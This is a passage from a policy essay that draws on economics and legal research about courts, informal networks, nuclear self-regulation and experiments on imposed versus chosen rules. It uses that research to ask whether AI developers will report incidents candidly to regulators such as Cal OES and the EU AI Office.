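An outside ruler can also earn trust by governing well. *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2016) compared people living close to either side of the old Habsburg border where it cuts through Eastern European countries. Within each country, both sides have had the same national institutions for about a century, but the researchers found more trust in courts and police, and less corruption in them, on the formerly Habsburg side. Tests using invented borders, and tests for older differences between the areas, supported the conclusion that the empire was the cause.

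They had started from the idea that the empire's well-respected administration built trust among the people it governed. If so, the hopeful account is right that officials can earn reliance through service. But the finding also fits the argument of Boettke and colleagues, since it means trust in today's courts depends on what officials did generations ago. A body that opened in 2026 has no such record, and AI developers will make their first decisions about it long before it can build one.

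### Telling villagers about faster courts

Reputation can sometimes change faster than that. One example comes from an experiment in rural Punjab, Pakistan, where villagers can take a dispute to a state court or to a panchayat, a council of elders that works outside state law and enforces its rulings through social pressure. Courts are slow and expensive. Villagers estimated that a theft case costing 1,000 rupees to settle before the elders would cost about 23,000 in court.

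Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues (2019), in *Trust in State and Non-State Actors*, surveyed 2,986 men in 2015 and another 872 in 2019. Surveyors asked the men how likely they were to use each forum, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then truthfully told many of them that a new policy in Multan, a nearby district, had cleared 6,000 pending cases in two months and cut the backlog by 20%. They added that the policy now applied in the men's own district and might clear most pending cases there within a year. Of the men, 98% said they had not heard this before.

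The men's expected use of the courts rose by 0.8 points, from about 4.1. Their expected use of the elders fell by 0.55, although the news had nothing to do with elders. In one game with real money, each man could keep 250 rupees, about two-thirds of a day's earnings, or give some of it to a fund that would help other people go to court. The average gift rose by about 15 rupees, from 105. The average gift to a similar fund for disputes before the elders fell by about 10 rupees.

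To check whether the men were trying to please the surveyors, the researchers gave another group only a surveyor's personal opinion that the state system was good. The opinion raised expected court use by 0.28 points, about a third as much as the news did, and did not significantly change the gifts. The pattern also held in a version of the game where nobody could trace a gift to the man who made it.

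The researchers favor the explanation that support for the elders fell because people adjust their beliefs to suit the institutions they expect to use. A villager who now plans to go to court has less reason to think well of the elders, and as his opinion of them falls he has more reason to choose the court. Opinions of state hospitals and local sports clubs did not fall in the same way, so the men were not simply rating everything lower by comparison with the courts.

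The experiment measured what the men said and gave on the day, and the researchers did not follow them to see who went to court. After the news, the men's rating of their likely use of elders fell from about 6.5 to around 6, but it was still higher than their rating for courts, which was around 5.

The courts gained about a third more when the same report came from the national broadcaster, which villagers trusted more than private channels. Developers deciding whether to use Cal OES have had little news about it, because outsiders cannot yet see how it treats the companies that write to it.

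### Why Russian firms went to court

Companies have more to hide than villagers do, and Russian firms in the 1990s had a lot to hide. Many paid criminal gangs, and later corrupt police, to collect debts and enforce contracts. Then they began to sue one another instead. Gans-Morse (2017), in *Demand for Law and the Security of Property Rights*, counted about 200,000 cases brought by firms in Russia's commercial courts in 1994 and more than a million in 2010. A rise in disputes does not seem to explain the increase, because firms reported fewer violations in 2007 than in 2000.

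In 2010 he surveyed 301 firms in eight cities. When asked how they would defend a building or factory against a competitor, managers rated the commercial courts 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 and criminal groups 1.9. Compared with ten years earlier, 54% said they were more willing to go to court and 6% said they were less willing. A tax lawyer told him that the hard part of the job in the 1990s had been persuading businesspeople that a case was worth bringing.

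Gans-Morse attributes firms' turn to the courts to changes within the firms. The courts had improved only modestly and the state had in many ways become more corrupt, which doesn't fit a simple version of the hopeful account, where firms use courts more because the courts get better. In the 1990s firms commonly hid revenue from the tax authorities, so suing risked exposing their own books. That risk shrank as more of them paid their taxes. Ownership also became more settled, and owners who had been fighting over newly privatised factories came to want long-term profits, which violence and bribery put in danger.

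His model works much like the reporting formula, with an important addition. It describes a dispute between two firms over an asset, and gives each quantity other than the asset's value a number between 0 and 1. The effectiveness of the courts is α, and γ stands for the barriers that keep firms away from them, such as the fear of exposure. The effectiveness of force or bribery is β, and q is the chance that the state catches a firm using them, which he assumes to be below a quarter. Firms will settle on using the law only if:

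α ≥ 2β(1 − q) + γ

With illustrative values of α = 0.55, β = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and barriers of 0.1, the courts would need to score 0.58, so every firm uses force. If the barriers fall to 0.02, the courts need to score only 0.50, and lawful business becomes possible even though the courts have not improved.

Firms may still not use the courts, because a firm that goes to court while its rivals use force will usually lose. With these numbers, going to court is worthwhile only when at least 36% of other firms do so. Until courts reach a higher threshold, here 0.62, firms can keep using force because each expects the others to. Penalties and good service may therefore have little effect at first and a large effect later.

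Gans-Morse concludes in *Property Rights in Post-Soviet Russia* (2017) that building legal institutions was not enough to get firms to use them in the 1990s, and that use could grow in the 2000s without a stronger state. This supports the idea that companies use institutions when doing so benefits them, but it undermines the assumption that governments can get companies to use institutions simply by improving them.

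Some of the new lawsuits also involved informal connections, which nearly 14% of the firms in the 2010 survey admitted to using in the commercial courts. A Moscow lawyer told Gans-Morse that connections were unnecessary in most cases but probably necessary in large or political ones. Frontier AI developers are few and well known, so their dealings with a regulator will often be political.

### Asking for help and handing over evidence

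A firm with an unpaid invoice goes to court because a judge can make someone else pay. The firm chooses which dispute to bring, when to bring it and much of the evidence. An AI regulator mainly asks developers to report their own failures, which officials may then use against them, so for developers b is small and c is large in the formula. The findings from Pakistan and Russia therefore apply best to people with a complaint to bring, such as AI users or the operator of a service that an AI agent has attacked, and less well to developers who must report on themselves.

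This difference also complicates the case for heavy fines. F is the penalty for keeping quiet, but a report may expose unsafe conduct that carries a penalty of its own. Call that penalty G, and let s be the chance that reporting leads to it. If the event would otherwise surface and bring both penalties with probability p, a developer reports when:

c < pF + b − (s − p)G

Reporting usually makes officials more likely to act, so s is usually greater than p, and a larger G then makes a report less likely. In the European example, suppose that F and G are both $900 million and that a report doubles the chance of a fine for the conduct, from 10% to 20%. The $90 million incentive to report then disappears. Heavy fines for unsafe conduct may still make incidents rarer, but they give companies a reason to hide those that happen.

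Russian firms went to court more as exposure became less dangerous to them, which suggests that a regulator could gain more from making candour safer than from raising fines. The European Commission's assurance about admissions of wrongdoing and California's separation of its reporting office from its prosecutors both reduce the risk, but officials could still later use a report against its sender.

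Even a well-designed office would probably hear first from the companies with the least to hide. *Political Property Rights* (Bhandari 2020) describes a similar pattern in a survey experiment with firms in Senegal. Formal contracts made firms more willing to use legal enforcement, but they also widened the gap between firms in the formal economy and those outside it. If AI developers behave similarly, careful ones will supply most of the early reports, and officials will know least about the companies that most need oversight.

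## The case that informal networks decide what gets used

Which developers report first may depend on whom they know as well as how much they have to hide. Before writing to a regulator, a company lawyer will probably consult a partner at an outside law firm, a counterpart at another company, or a former colleague who now works at the agency. People who hold the third position think these conversations decide whether developers use an oversight body. In their view, developers will use it if their contacts already deal with it, and mostly won't otherwise.

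On this view, legislators need to know how a new body will affect existing relationships. Even a well-run body could either support those relationships, for instance by punishing a company that abuses a confidence, or compete with them by giving people somewhere else to go, so that they need one another less.

### Businesses that settle disputes without their contracts

American manufacturers in the 1960s had good courts but mostly avoided them. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, nearly all in Wisconsin, to find out when firms used contract law.

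Many orders had no valid contract. Buyers and sellers sent each other forms with their own terms in small print on the back. The terms often clashed, and clerks filed both forms without reading them. A packaging manufacturer checked its orders from a few days in each of four years in the 1950s and found that between 60% and 75% lacked agreed terms or a binding contract.

Firms that had a contract seldom mentioned it when something went wrong. Under the law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. One purchasing agent told him that if you want to do business again, "You don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other". A law firm with more than 40 lawyers and a large commercial practice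 took about six contract cases to trial a year.

Firms could manage this way because they had other means of punishing one another. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. If a delivery was late, the salesman faced an angry customer and then put pressure on his own factory. Word of bad conduct spread at trade association meetings, and some buyers sent their suppliers report cards. Even threatening legal action damaged goodwill, and a lawsuit usually ended the relationship. The people who sued were often those with no relationship left to protect, such as car dealers whose manufacturer had cancelled their franchise.

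Macaulay also found that departments within a company disagreed about contracts. Sales staff disliked them, while finance staff and outside lawyers wanted more of them, and in-house lawyers usually heard about a dispute only after the businesspeople had failed to settle it. An AI developer could easily have the same split, with engineers preferring to phone a counterpart and lawyers preferring to file a form. The company's use of an oversight body would then depend partly on who learns of an incident first.

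Legal rights still mattered even when nobody mentioned the law, because a buyer who asks for what both sides accept as a right has a stronger bargaining position than one who asks for a favour. An oversight body could likewise influence how developers treat one another even if it receives hardly any reports, which is another reason not to read too much into a low count.

The study was preliminary, and Macaulay warned that sampling bias could be considerable, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. Decades later, in a comment in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he wrote that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers had since largely supported his article, though he was judging his own work. In *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, he also recalls a Polish sociologist telling him that managers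 of her country's industrial enterprises behaved much like his American businessmen. If she was right, the habit does not depend on American law or private ownership.

### What courts add between strangers

After communism, governments in Eastern Europe were building new commercial courts just as firms were losing their old trading partners and looking for new ones. For *Courts and Relational Contracts* (2002), Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff surveyed 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. They measured trust by the share of a bill that a seller let its customer pay after delivery. About 68% of managers said a firm could use the courts to enforce a contract.

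Managers who believed in the courts let customers pay about 5 percentage points more of the bill late. Nearly all of this difference came from new customers. The gap between believers and doubters was 16.6 points in relationships less than two months old, and 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, in those more than a year old. Personal knowledge mattered at least as much as the courts did overall. Sellers let customers they had found through other firms, friends or family pay about 15 points more of the bill late than customers they had known nothing about. Trust also grew quickly, since customers of more than two months paid 12 points more of the bill late than newer ones.

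The managers' beliefs about the courts were not assigned at random, so a trusting person might both speak well of the courts and give generous credit. The length of their customer relationships cannot explain the result, because managers who believed in the courts did not have newer customers than the others.

Relationships also kept newcomers out. The researchers asked managers if they would drop a supplier for an unknown firm that charged 10% less. Managers who trusted the courts were more willing to switch. A company that relies on people it knows misses better offers from others.

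Relationships still matter where courts work well, however, for reasons the researchers take from earlier legal scholarship. Trading partners understand each other's business better than a judge does. They can match their response to the seriousness of a lapse, whereas a court must usually find a firm liable or not. They can also act on evidence that no court would admit, such as a run of small disappointments. In the three countries where the survey asked, 61% of firms said they always or almost always settled disputes without a third party. Polish firms ended the relationship after 98% of disputes that went to court and 78% of those that did not, although they probably took their worst disputes to court.

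This evidence suggests that people with no contacts inside the large AI developers have the most reason to use a public oversight body. Two companies whose security teams already talk every week would gain little from one.

### Games in Indian villages

Economists tested how the same two people deal with each other with and without enforcement, which a survey cannot show. They worked in villages in the southern Indian state of Karnataka where researchers had already recorded 12 kinds of ties, including kinship, lending and advice. They measured social distance by counting the steps between people in the network, so a friend's friend is two steps away.

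Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2016), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, recruited 20 people in each of 34 villages and paired them at random. In every round one player received 250 rupees, about two days' wages, and the other received nothing. After each round, a ball was drawn to decide whether the game ended, with a one-in-six chance that it did. Players who dislike risk do best by sharing each time, since either could be the unlucky one in the next round. In one version of the game the experimenters enforced the sharing agreement. In another, the lucky player could break it and keep the money.

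Without enforcement, only socially close pairs kept sharing. Each extra step of social distance cut transfers by 3.5% and made players' final incomes 6.6% more variable, relative to the averages with enforcement. Players also shared more with well-connected partners. When the experimenters enforced the agreement, neither social distance nor a partner's connections made a difference.

The experimenters enforced every agreement at no cost, and no player had to accuse a neighbour to get help. Real regulators work more slowly, miss many violations and need someone to come forward, so the result doesn't show that a formal body can replace a network completely.

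A second experiment made one of the villagers the enforcer. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2015), in *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, ran it in 40 villages with 24 people in each. One player, the sender, had 60 rupees and could pass any of it to a second player, the receiver. The researchers tripled whatever the sender passed on, and the receiver then decided how much to give back. A sender who expected a fair return had reason to pass on more, which left more for both to share. In some games a third villager watched, and in others the third villager could also fine the receiver. According to the study's first version, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2014), *Social Structure and Institutional Design*, each rupee the third villager spent on a fine cost the receiver four.

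Adding a third villager made no difference on average, but the effect depended on who that villager was. The researchers ranked villagers by how widely their contacts, and their contacts' contacts, reached. When the punisher was at the 75th percentile of this ranking instead of the 25th, senders passed on more, by 21% of the average amount. About two-fifths of the increase came from being watched by someone whose opinion spreads widely, and three-fifths from that person's power to fine. The estimate for being watched is less certain because it becomes very noisy without the researchers' statistical controls.

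Well-connected punishers helped most when the two players were socially distant. Close pairs did well by themselves, and adding a third party tended to crowd out their cooperation. A punisher on the edge of the village's network was worse than no punisher. High caste or a leading position in the village, such as running its school, did not make up for a lack of connections.

These findings are the best experimental support for the third position. A villager with few connections had the same power to fine as a well-connected one but did harm with it. If this carries over to AI, an office staffed by people unknown in the industry could weaken existing cooperation among developers, while an office with respected staff could help companies that have no ties to one another. However, the experiment involved neighbours playing for about a day's pay, and a fine on an AI company could be large enough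 to matter whoever imposes it.

Formal institutions can also weaken networks outside the laboratory. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, covers 75 villages in Karnataka, 43 of which gained access to microfinance (small loans from a formal lender). Social networks shrank more in those 43 villages than in the rest. Ties between households that were unlikely to borrow disappeared at least as often as ties involving likely borrowers, so some people lost contacts without gaining a loan. A randomised trial in Hyderabad gave similar results. A lender differs from a regulator, but the example shows that a useful new service can damage relationships among people who never use it.

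### When a relationship keeps people honest

A little algebra shows why a formal body can push cooperation either way. Suppose two AI developers agree to warn each other about flaws they find. In each period, a developer can keep the agreement or cheat, by using the other's warnings while keeping quiet about its own problems. Three payoffs matter:

- T, what a developer gets in the period when it cheats;
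- R, what it gets in each period when both cooperate;
- P, what it gets in each period after the agreement has broken down.

T is greater than R, and R is greater than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. If it always cooperates, its total payoff is R/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when:

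R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the developers must give the next period at least half the weight of the present one. A new public body could change any of the three payoffs:

| Effect of the new body | T | R | P | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
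| It looks after developers whose agreement has broken down | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| It penalises cheating | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| It does both | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| It makes cooperation itself more valuable | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

If a state agency sends good warnings to everybody, a developer has less to lose when its partner stops trusting it, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain. A penalty for hiding flaws makes cooperation easier to sustain, so an agency that does both can leave private cooperation unchanged.

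The calculation assumes that each developer immediately sees when the other cheats. If cheating stays hidden for two periods instead of one, the weight needed in the first row rises from 0.50 to about 0.71. A body that only reveals incidents could therefore strengthen a network.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found similar effects in a model of pay in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993 working paper, final version 1994). In the model, an employer can offer two kinds of bonus. A formal bonus depends on something measurable, such as sales, and a court will enforce it, but the measure gives a distorted picture of what the worker contributes. An informal bonus depends on the employer's judgement of the worker. No court can enforce it, so the employer pays only if the worker's future trust is worth more than the bonus.

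An employer that breaks its word can offer only formal bonuses from then on. If the formal measure is good enough to run the business profitably, breaking a promise costs the employer little, as when P is high. If the measure is nearly perfect, the worker can't believe any informal promise. If the measure is too poor to use alone, an employer that breaks its word loses the whole business. In that case, a modest formal bonus makes the relationship more valuable, as when R rises, so the employer can credibly promise a larger informal bonus.

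In the economists' illustrative figures, the informal bonus depends sharply on how distorted the formal measure is. They express the distortion as a variance, which is zero for a perfect measure. Below about 0.92, the employer cannot sustain any informal bonus. Above that the bonus grows, and by their formulas it peaks at 0.74 of the worker's full contribution when the variance is about 3.17, where the formal measure becomes just too distorted to be profitable by itself. The bonus then falls slowly towards 0.69, its level with no formal measure at all. Applying this to regulators is a loose analogy, but it suggests that an oversight body with modest powers may support private cooperation better than its critics expect.

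### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is a long-running example. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The electricity companies that ran nuclear plants then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check one another's safety. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended the idea, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

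Slides by Ellis, INPO's former chief executive, list what made it work. The companies had been through a crisis together, one strong leader (W. S. Lee of Duke Power) drove the project, and an ultimatum made membership mandatory. Employees of one company joined inspections at others, and peer pressure was also important. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the change, calls this "communitarian regulation" and judges it a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' dependence on each other's performance. A presidential commission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, later said that the oil drilling industry's reputation likewise depends on its worst performers.

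Plants did become more reliable. Slides from a 2011 talk, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after the accident. Output rose from 63% to 91% of the plant's potential, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. The talk presented the industry's case for self-regulation, and its figures cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the government, which wrote more rules and enforced them harder after the accident, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

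The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced this question when it considered an INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that the oil industry will not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that government oversight is not enough by itself. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any new industry body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

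In the nuclear industry the two already worked together. Ellis says that INPO pursues excellence while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, enforces the minimum, and that INPO does some accreditation for the NRC. INPO and the NRC jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's submission under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A plant also needs government permission to operate. In the algebra, a regulator that can shut down a plant lowers T, because a company gains less by cutting corners, and may lower P, because a company that falls out with its peers must face the regulator without their help.

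Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, credits financial incentives instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents, plant owners in effect insure one another, so each pays for the others' mistakes. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This explanation gives the regulator a smaller role, but it still depends on a federal law, so on either account a formal rule backed the peer pressure.

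Peer pressure may also weaken when new companies arrive. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (April 2026), Camacho reported that several nuclear startups were balking at joining INPO. Their founders were not operating plants during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and they have fewer ties to the companies that were.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from the nuclear model for AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. But an AI company has less to fear than a nuclear operator if its peers lose patience with it, because none of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a developer to get a licence before training a model.

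### Insiders and outsiders

Networks can also do harm, because they shut out people without connections and can lead members to protect one another. In Karnataka, only 16% of the pairs of players in the second experiment were within two steps of each other, so most villagers could not count on social ties to keep a stranger honest. Eastern European firms stayed with suppliers they knew and turned down cheaper ones. Most people whom an AI system might harm have no contacts at the companies that build it.

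Closeness between a regulator and its industry carries a similar risk. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio prepared an emergency order to close it for inspection. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to inspector general findings reported in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* accuses the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

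Defenders of the third position can accept most of this. Exclusion is a good argument for having a formal body, and the evidence from Eastern Europe and India shows that such a body helps most when people do not know each other. But abolishing the network would not stop members from protecting one another, since the officials who held back at Davis-Besse worked for a public agency with full legal powers. A regulator needs to be close enough to the industry for companies to talk to it, and it also needs critics whom the industry cannot privately win over.

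*The Nation* argues that nuclear safety culture began with such critics, the protesters who opposed plants like Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire. To be credible, they had to learn to find each plant's faults and master the law that governed it. Outsiders who want to challenge an AI developer face a harder task, because they can seldom inspect its systems and the public cannot read the incident reports it sends to Cal OES.

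## What changes when a rule is imposed and not chosen

The three positions differ on whether a rule works worse just because outsiders set it. If imposed bodies tend to exist only on paper, companies should comply better with a rule they agreed to than with an identical one a legislature forced on them. If enforcement and usefulness matter most, the two rules should work about equally well. If networks matter most, agreement should help mainly by letting companies know what to expect of one another. Historical cases are weak evidence on this, because the countries and companies that choose a rule are usually the ones most willing to follow it. Economists have therefore run laboratory experiments that give several groups the same rule but let only some of them choose it.

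### The same fine, chosen by vote or set by a computer

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, students were randomly paired with someone in their group, and each chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, two defectors earned 40 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 60 while the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only 7% of students cooperated.

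Each group then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's reward from 60 points to 48, so cooperating with a cooperator now earned more than defecting, but only by two points. A student who cared only about money would still cooperate only if the chance that their partner would cooperate was above 15 in 16, so the fine could work only if students also had confidence in one another.

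After the vote, the computer determined at random whether it would count. If it counted, the majority's choice applied, and the computer broke any tie. If not, the computer determined at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether the group or the computer had made the choice. In the next round, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it.

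That 22-point gap overstates the effect of choosing. Groups that chose the fine contained more people who wanted it, and such people may cooperate more under any arrangement. Economists call this selection. But everyone had voted, even in the groups where the computer ignored the result, so the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way:

| Student's own vote | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
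|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Having a say made supporters of the fine much more cooperative but at first had no effect on its opponents. A few rounds later, the opponents also cooperated more where the group had chosen the fine, partly because they had met supporters who cooperated, but that effect then faded.

Students in groups that voted for the fine cooperated 55 percentage points more than students in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to selection, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. An imposed fine therefore had most of the effect of a chosen one, though the difference was not trivial.

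Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) later reanalysed the data in *The Democracy Effect* with a simpler correction for selection, giving supporters and opponents the same weight in each group as they had among all the students. The gap shrank from 22 points to 13. They then ran a new experiment with 216 students at the University of York, who added up numbers for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Students whose group had voted for payment per correct answer got about 48 sums right, compared with 41 when the computer had imposed it. After the same correction, the difference fell to 3.5 sums, which could be due to chance.

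The researchers suggest that choosing a rule may help only when each person's best action depends on what others will do. A student adding numbers earns the same whether or not the rest of the group is keen. If this holds for companies, who set the rule should matter little for a duty to publish a safety framework, because a developer can publish one whatever its rivals do. It should matter more for reporting incidents candidly, because a company that reports alone gets all the bad press.

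### Weak and strong penalties

The size of the penalty also makes a difference. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland into groups of three and gave each student 20 points. Students could keep their points or contribute them to a common pool. Each point in the pool returned half a point to every group member, so contributing a point benefited the group but left the contributor half a point worse off. A student was 10 points better off keeping all 20 than contributing them all.

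The law in this experiment told students to pay in everything and fined those who did not. A weak fine took 4 points, less than the 10 that a student gained by disobeying, and a severe fine took 14. The experimenters imposed the law on some students and let others vote on it. On average, students paid in the following shares of their points:

| | Law imposed | Law put to a vote |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 30% | 19% (voters had rejected a law) |
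| Weak fine | 38% | 64% (voters had accepted it) |
| Severe fine | 93% | 96% (voters had accepted it) |

The severe fine worked equally well whether the experimenters imposed it or the group accepted it. The weak fine did almost nothing when imposed and much more when accepted, though with so few students that difference is only just statistically significant. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), the published version, reports the same pattern.

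Tyran and Feld think the vote worked by changing what people expected of one another. Students had to say in advance what they would do after every possible result. They expected the other two to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the law, and about 95% if both had. Students who expected more from others also contributed more. Once the law had passed, students who had voted against it contributed as much as its supporters.

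When Dal Bó and colleagues told some of the groups whose votes the computer had ignored how the majority had voted, the students' behavior did not change. Choosing a rule helped in both experiments, but the results support different explanations. On Tyran and Feld's account, a developer that publicly backs a safety law may reassure its rivals enough to change their conduct too. If the benefit instead comes from having had a say, only the companies that took part in the choice would get it.

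For a large developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation seems comparable to the weak fine in the experiment, so the companies' consent could make a real difference in California. The European maximum seems closer to the severe fine, but the experimenters caught every offender and the AI Office will not.

### What groups pick for themselves

People do not always prefer peer pressure when they can choose public rules instead. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014), 260 students in Copenhagen played a similar pooling game in groups of five. Before each of six phases, each group voted between two of three arrangements: no penalties, formal penalties or informal penalties. Under formal penalties, players were automatically fined for each point they kept back, and everyone also paid a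 fixed charge each round. Under informal penalties, any player could spend one point to take four from another.

About 80% of groups rejected informal penalties the first time, but between half and two-thirds accepted them when offered the same choice again, depending on the version of the game. With formal penalties, the fixed charge mattered most. When groups chose between no penalties and a fine large enough to make everyone contribute, more than 70% took the fine if it cost each player 2 points a round, and fewer than 20% did if it cost 8. Even at 8 points the fine was worth its cost in theory, since full cooperation would have earned each player 20 points more than no cooperation. In the final vote, formal penalties were more popular than informal ones only where the fine was large and its fixed charge low, and even there only 57% of groups chose them.

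The groups were mostly right about the costs. In the later phases, the gains from informal penalties exceeded their costs in every version of the game, while the gains from formal penalties did so only where those penalties were strong and cheap. Another 75 students went through the same phases without voting. Markussen and colleagues compared them with the students who voted and concluded that voting appears to have made both informal penalties and weak formal ones work better.

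In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups write their own formal penalties. The schemes were popular and efficient when they carried no fixed charge, and with practice the groups made the fines stronger and targeted free riders better. Under SB 53, developers likewise write their own safety frameworks.

Nearly all the evidence in favour of chosen rules, though, comes from games in which the voters themselves benefit from cooperation and lose money when someone dodges the penalties, so voting for a strict rule also protects their own earnings. A developer that writes a lax framework passes most of the risk to people outside the company, which limits how far this evidence applies to developers.

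### Outside rules that did harm

An imposed rule can also make people behave worse. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, in *Local environmental control and institutional crowding-out*, ran an experiment in rural Colombia around 2000. As EconPort's *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia* describes it, people in three villages decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a shared forest, knowing that cutting wood washed soil into the water supply. The experimenters then imposed an outside limit on some groups but enforced it only loosely. In theory the limit should have left everyone better off, but it did not, because people under it began to act more selfishly. Without it, they had balanced their own interest against the group's.

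The best-known case is a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Some parents collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, only a few dollars, for being more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level, while the other four saw no such change. When the centres dropped the fine, parents went on coming late.

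Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine became a price, so parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now buy the extra time cheaply. Tyran and Feld think that weak laws in general may improve conduct if people take the small penalty as a sign that something is wrong, but worsen it if they take the penalty as a charge for something acceptable. A developer's finance department could easily read a $1 million penalty as a charge. The Haifa result also suggests that repealing a badly set penalty might not bring the old habits back.

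The harm may take much longer to appear. In 2017 Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel published a study of the Kuba Kingdom, a state founded in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The kingdom had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, which the villages around it lacked. In experimental games, descendants of its subjects were more willing to break rules and cheat for money than people whose ancestors had lived just outside it. Lowes and her colleagues suggest that parents make less effort to teach honesty when the state already punishes dishonesty.

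This counts against the hopeful account of imposed bodies, because the Kuba state was capable by the standards of its region. It also conflicts with the evidence from the old Habsburg border, where good administration seems to have left people more trusting of courts and police. But the studies measured different things, and a person can trust a court and still cheat when nobody is looking. The Kuba pattern would appear in an AI company if engineers assumed that compliance staff would handle safety and so stopped raising dangers that the law does not list.

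### Outside rules that did as well or better

Other evidence points the opposite way. Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean (2014), in *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation*, tested two enforcement systems on about 350 people in northern Italy, Sicily and Kosovo. Participants first played a game in which one person hands money to another and hopes to get a fair share back, with nothing to enforce it. They then traded in a market where anyone could cheat. After ten rounds without enforcement, the researchers randomly assigned each session either a system that treated every trader alike or one that, like the Mafia, protected its own members. After ten more rounds, everyone played the original game again.

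People who had traded under the impartial system handed over 12% to 18% more than those who had traded under the partial one, and recipients were 20% to 31% more generous in return. No law covered this last game, so the effect of fair enforcement had spread to behaviour that nobody enforced. Region of origin helped explain who cheated in the market, except among those who traded under the impartial system. The researchers imposed both systems, so the comparison cannot show whether participants would have done better still under one they had chosen. It does suggest that an imposed body can strengthen informal norms if the people under it see it treat everyone the same way.

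The most direct challenge to the value of choosing a rule comes from a 2017 study in which Björn Vollan and four colleagues repeated Tyran and Feld's experiment in China. According to Markussen and Tyran's (2023) survey of this research, *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, participants cooperated more when the experimenters imposed the rule than when the group voted for it. Markussen and Tyran offer a cultural explanation, that taking part in a decision may make a rule feel legitimate mainly to people who expect to take part. But researchers have found benefits from voting in Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt and none in Liberia, so the results don't fit a simple split between Western and other societies.

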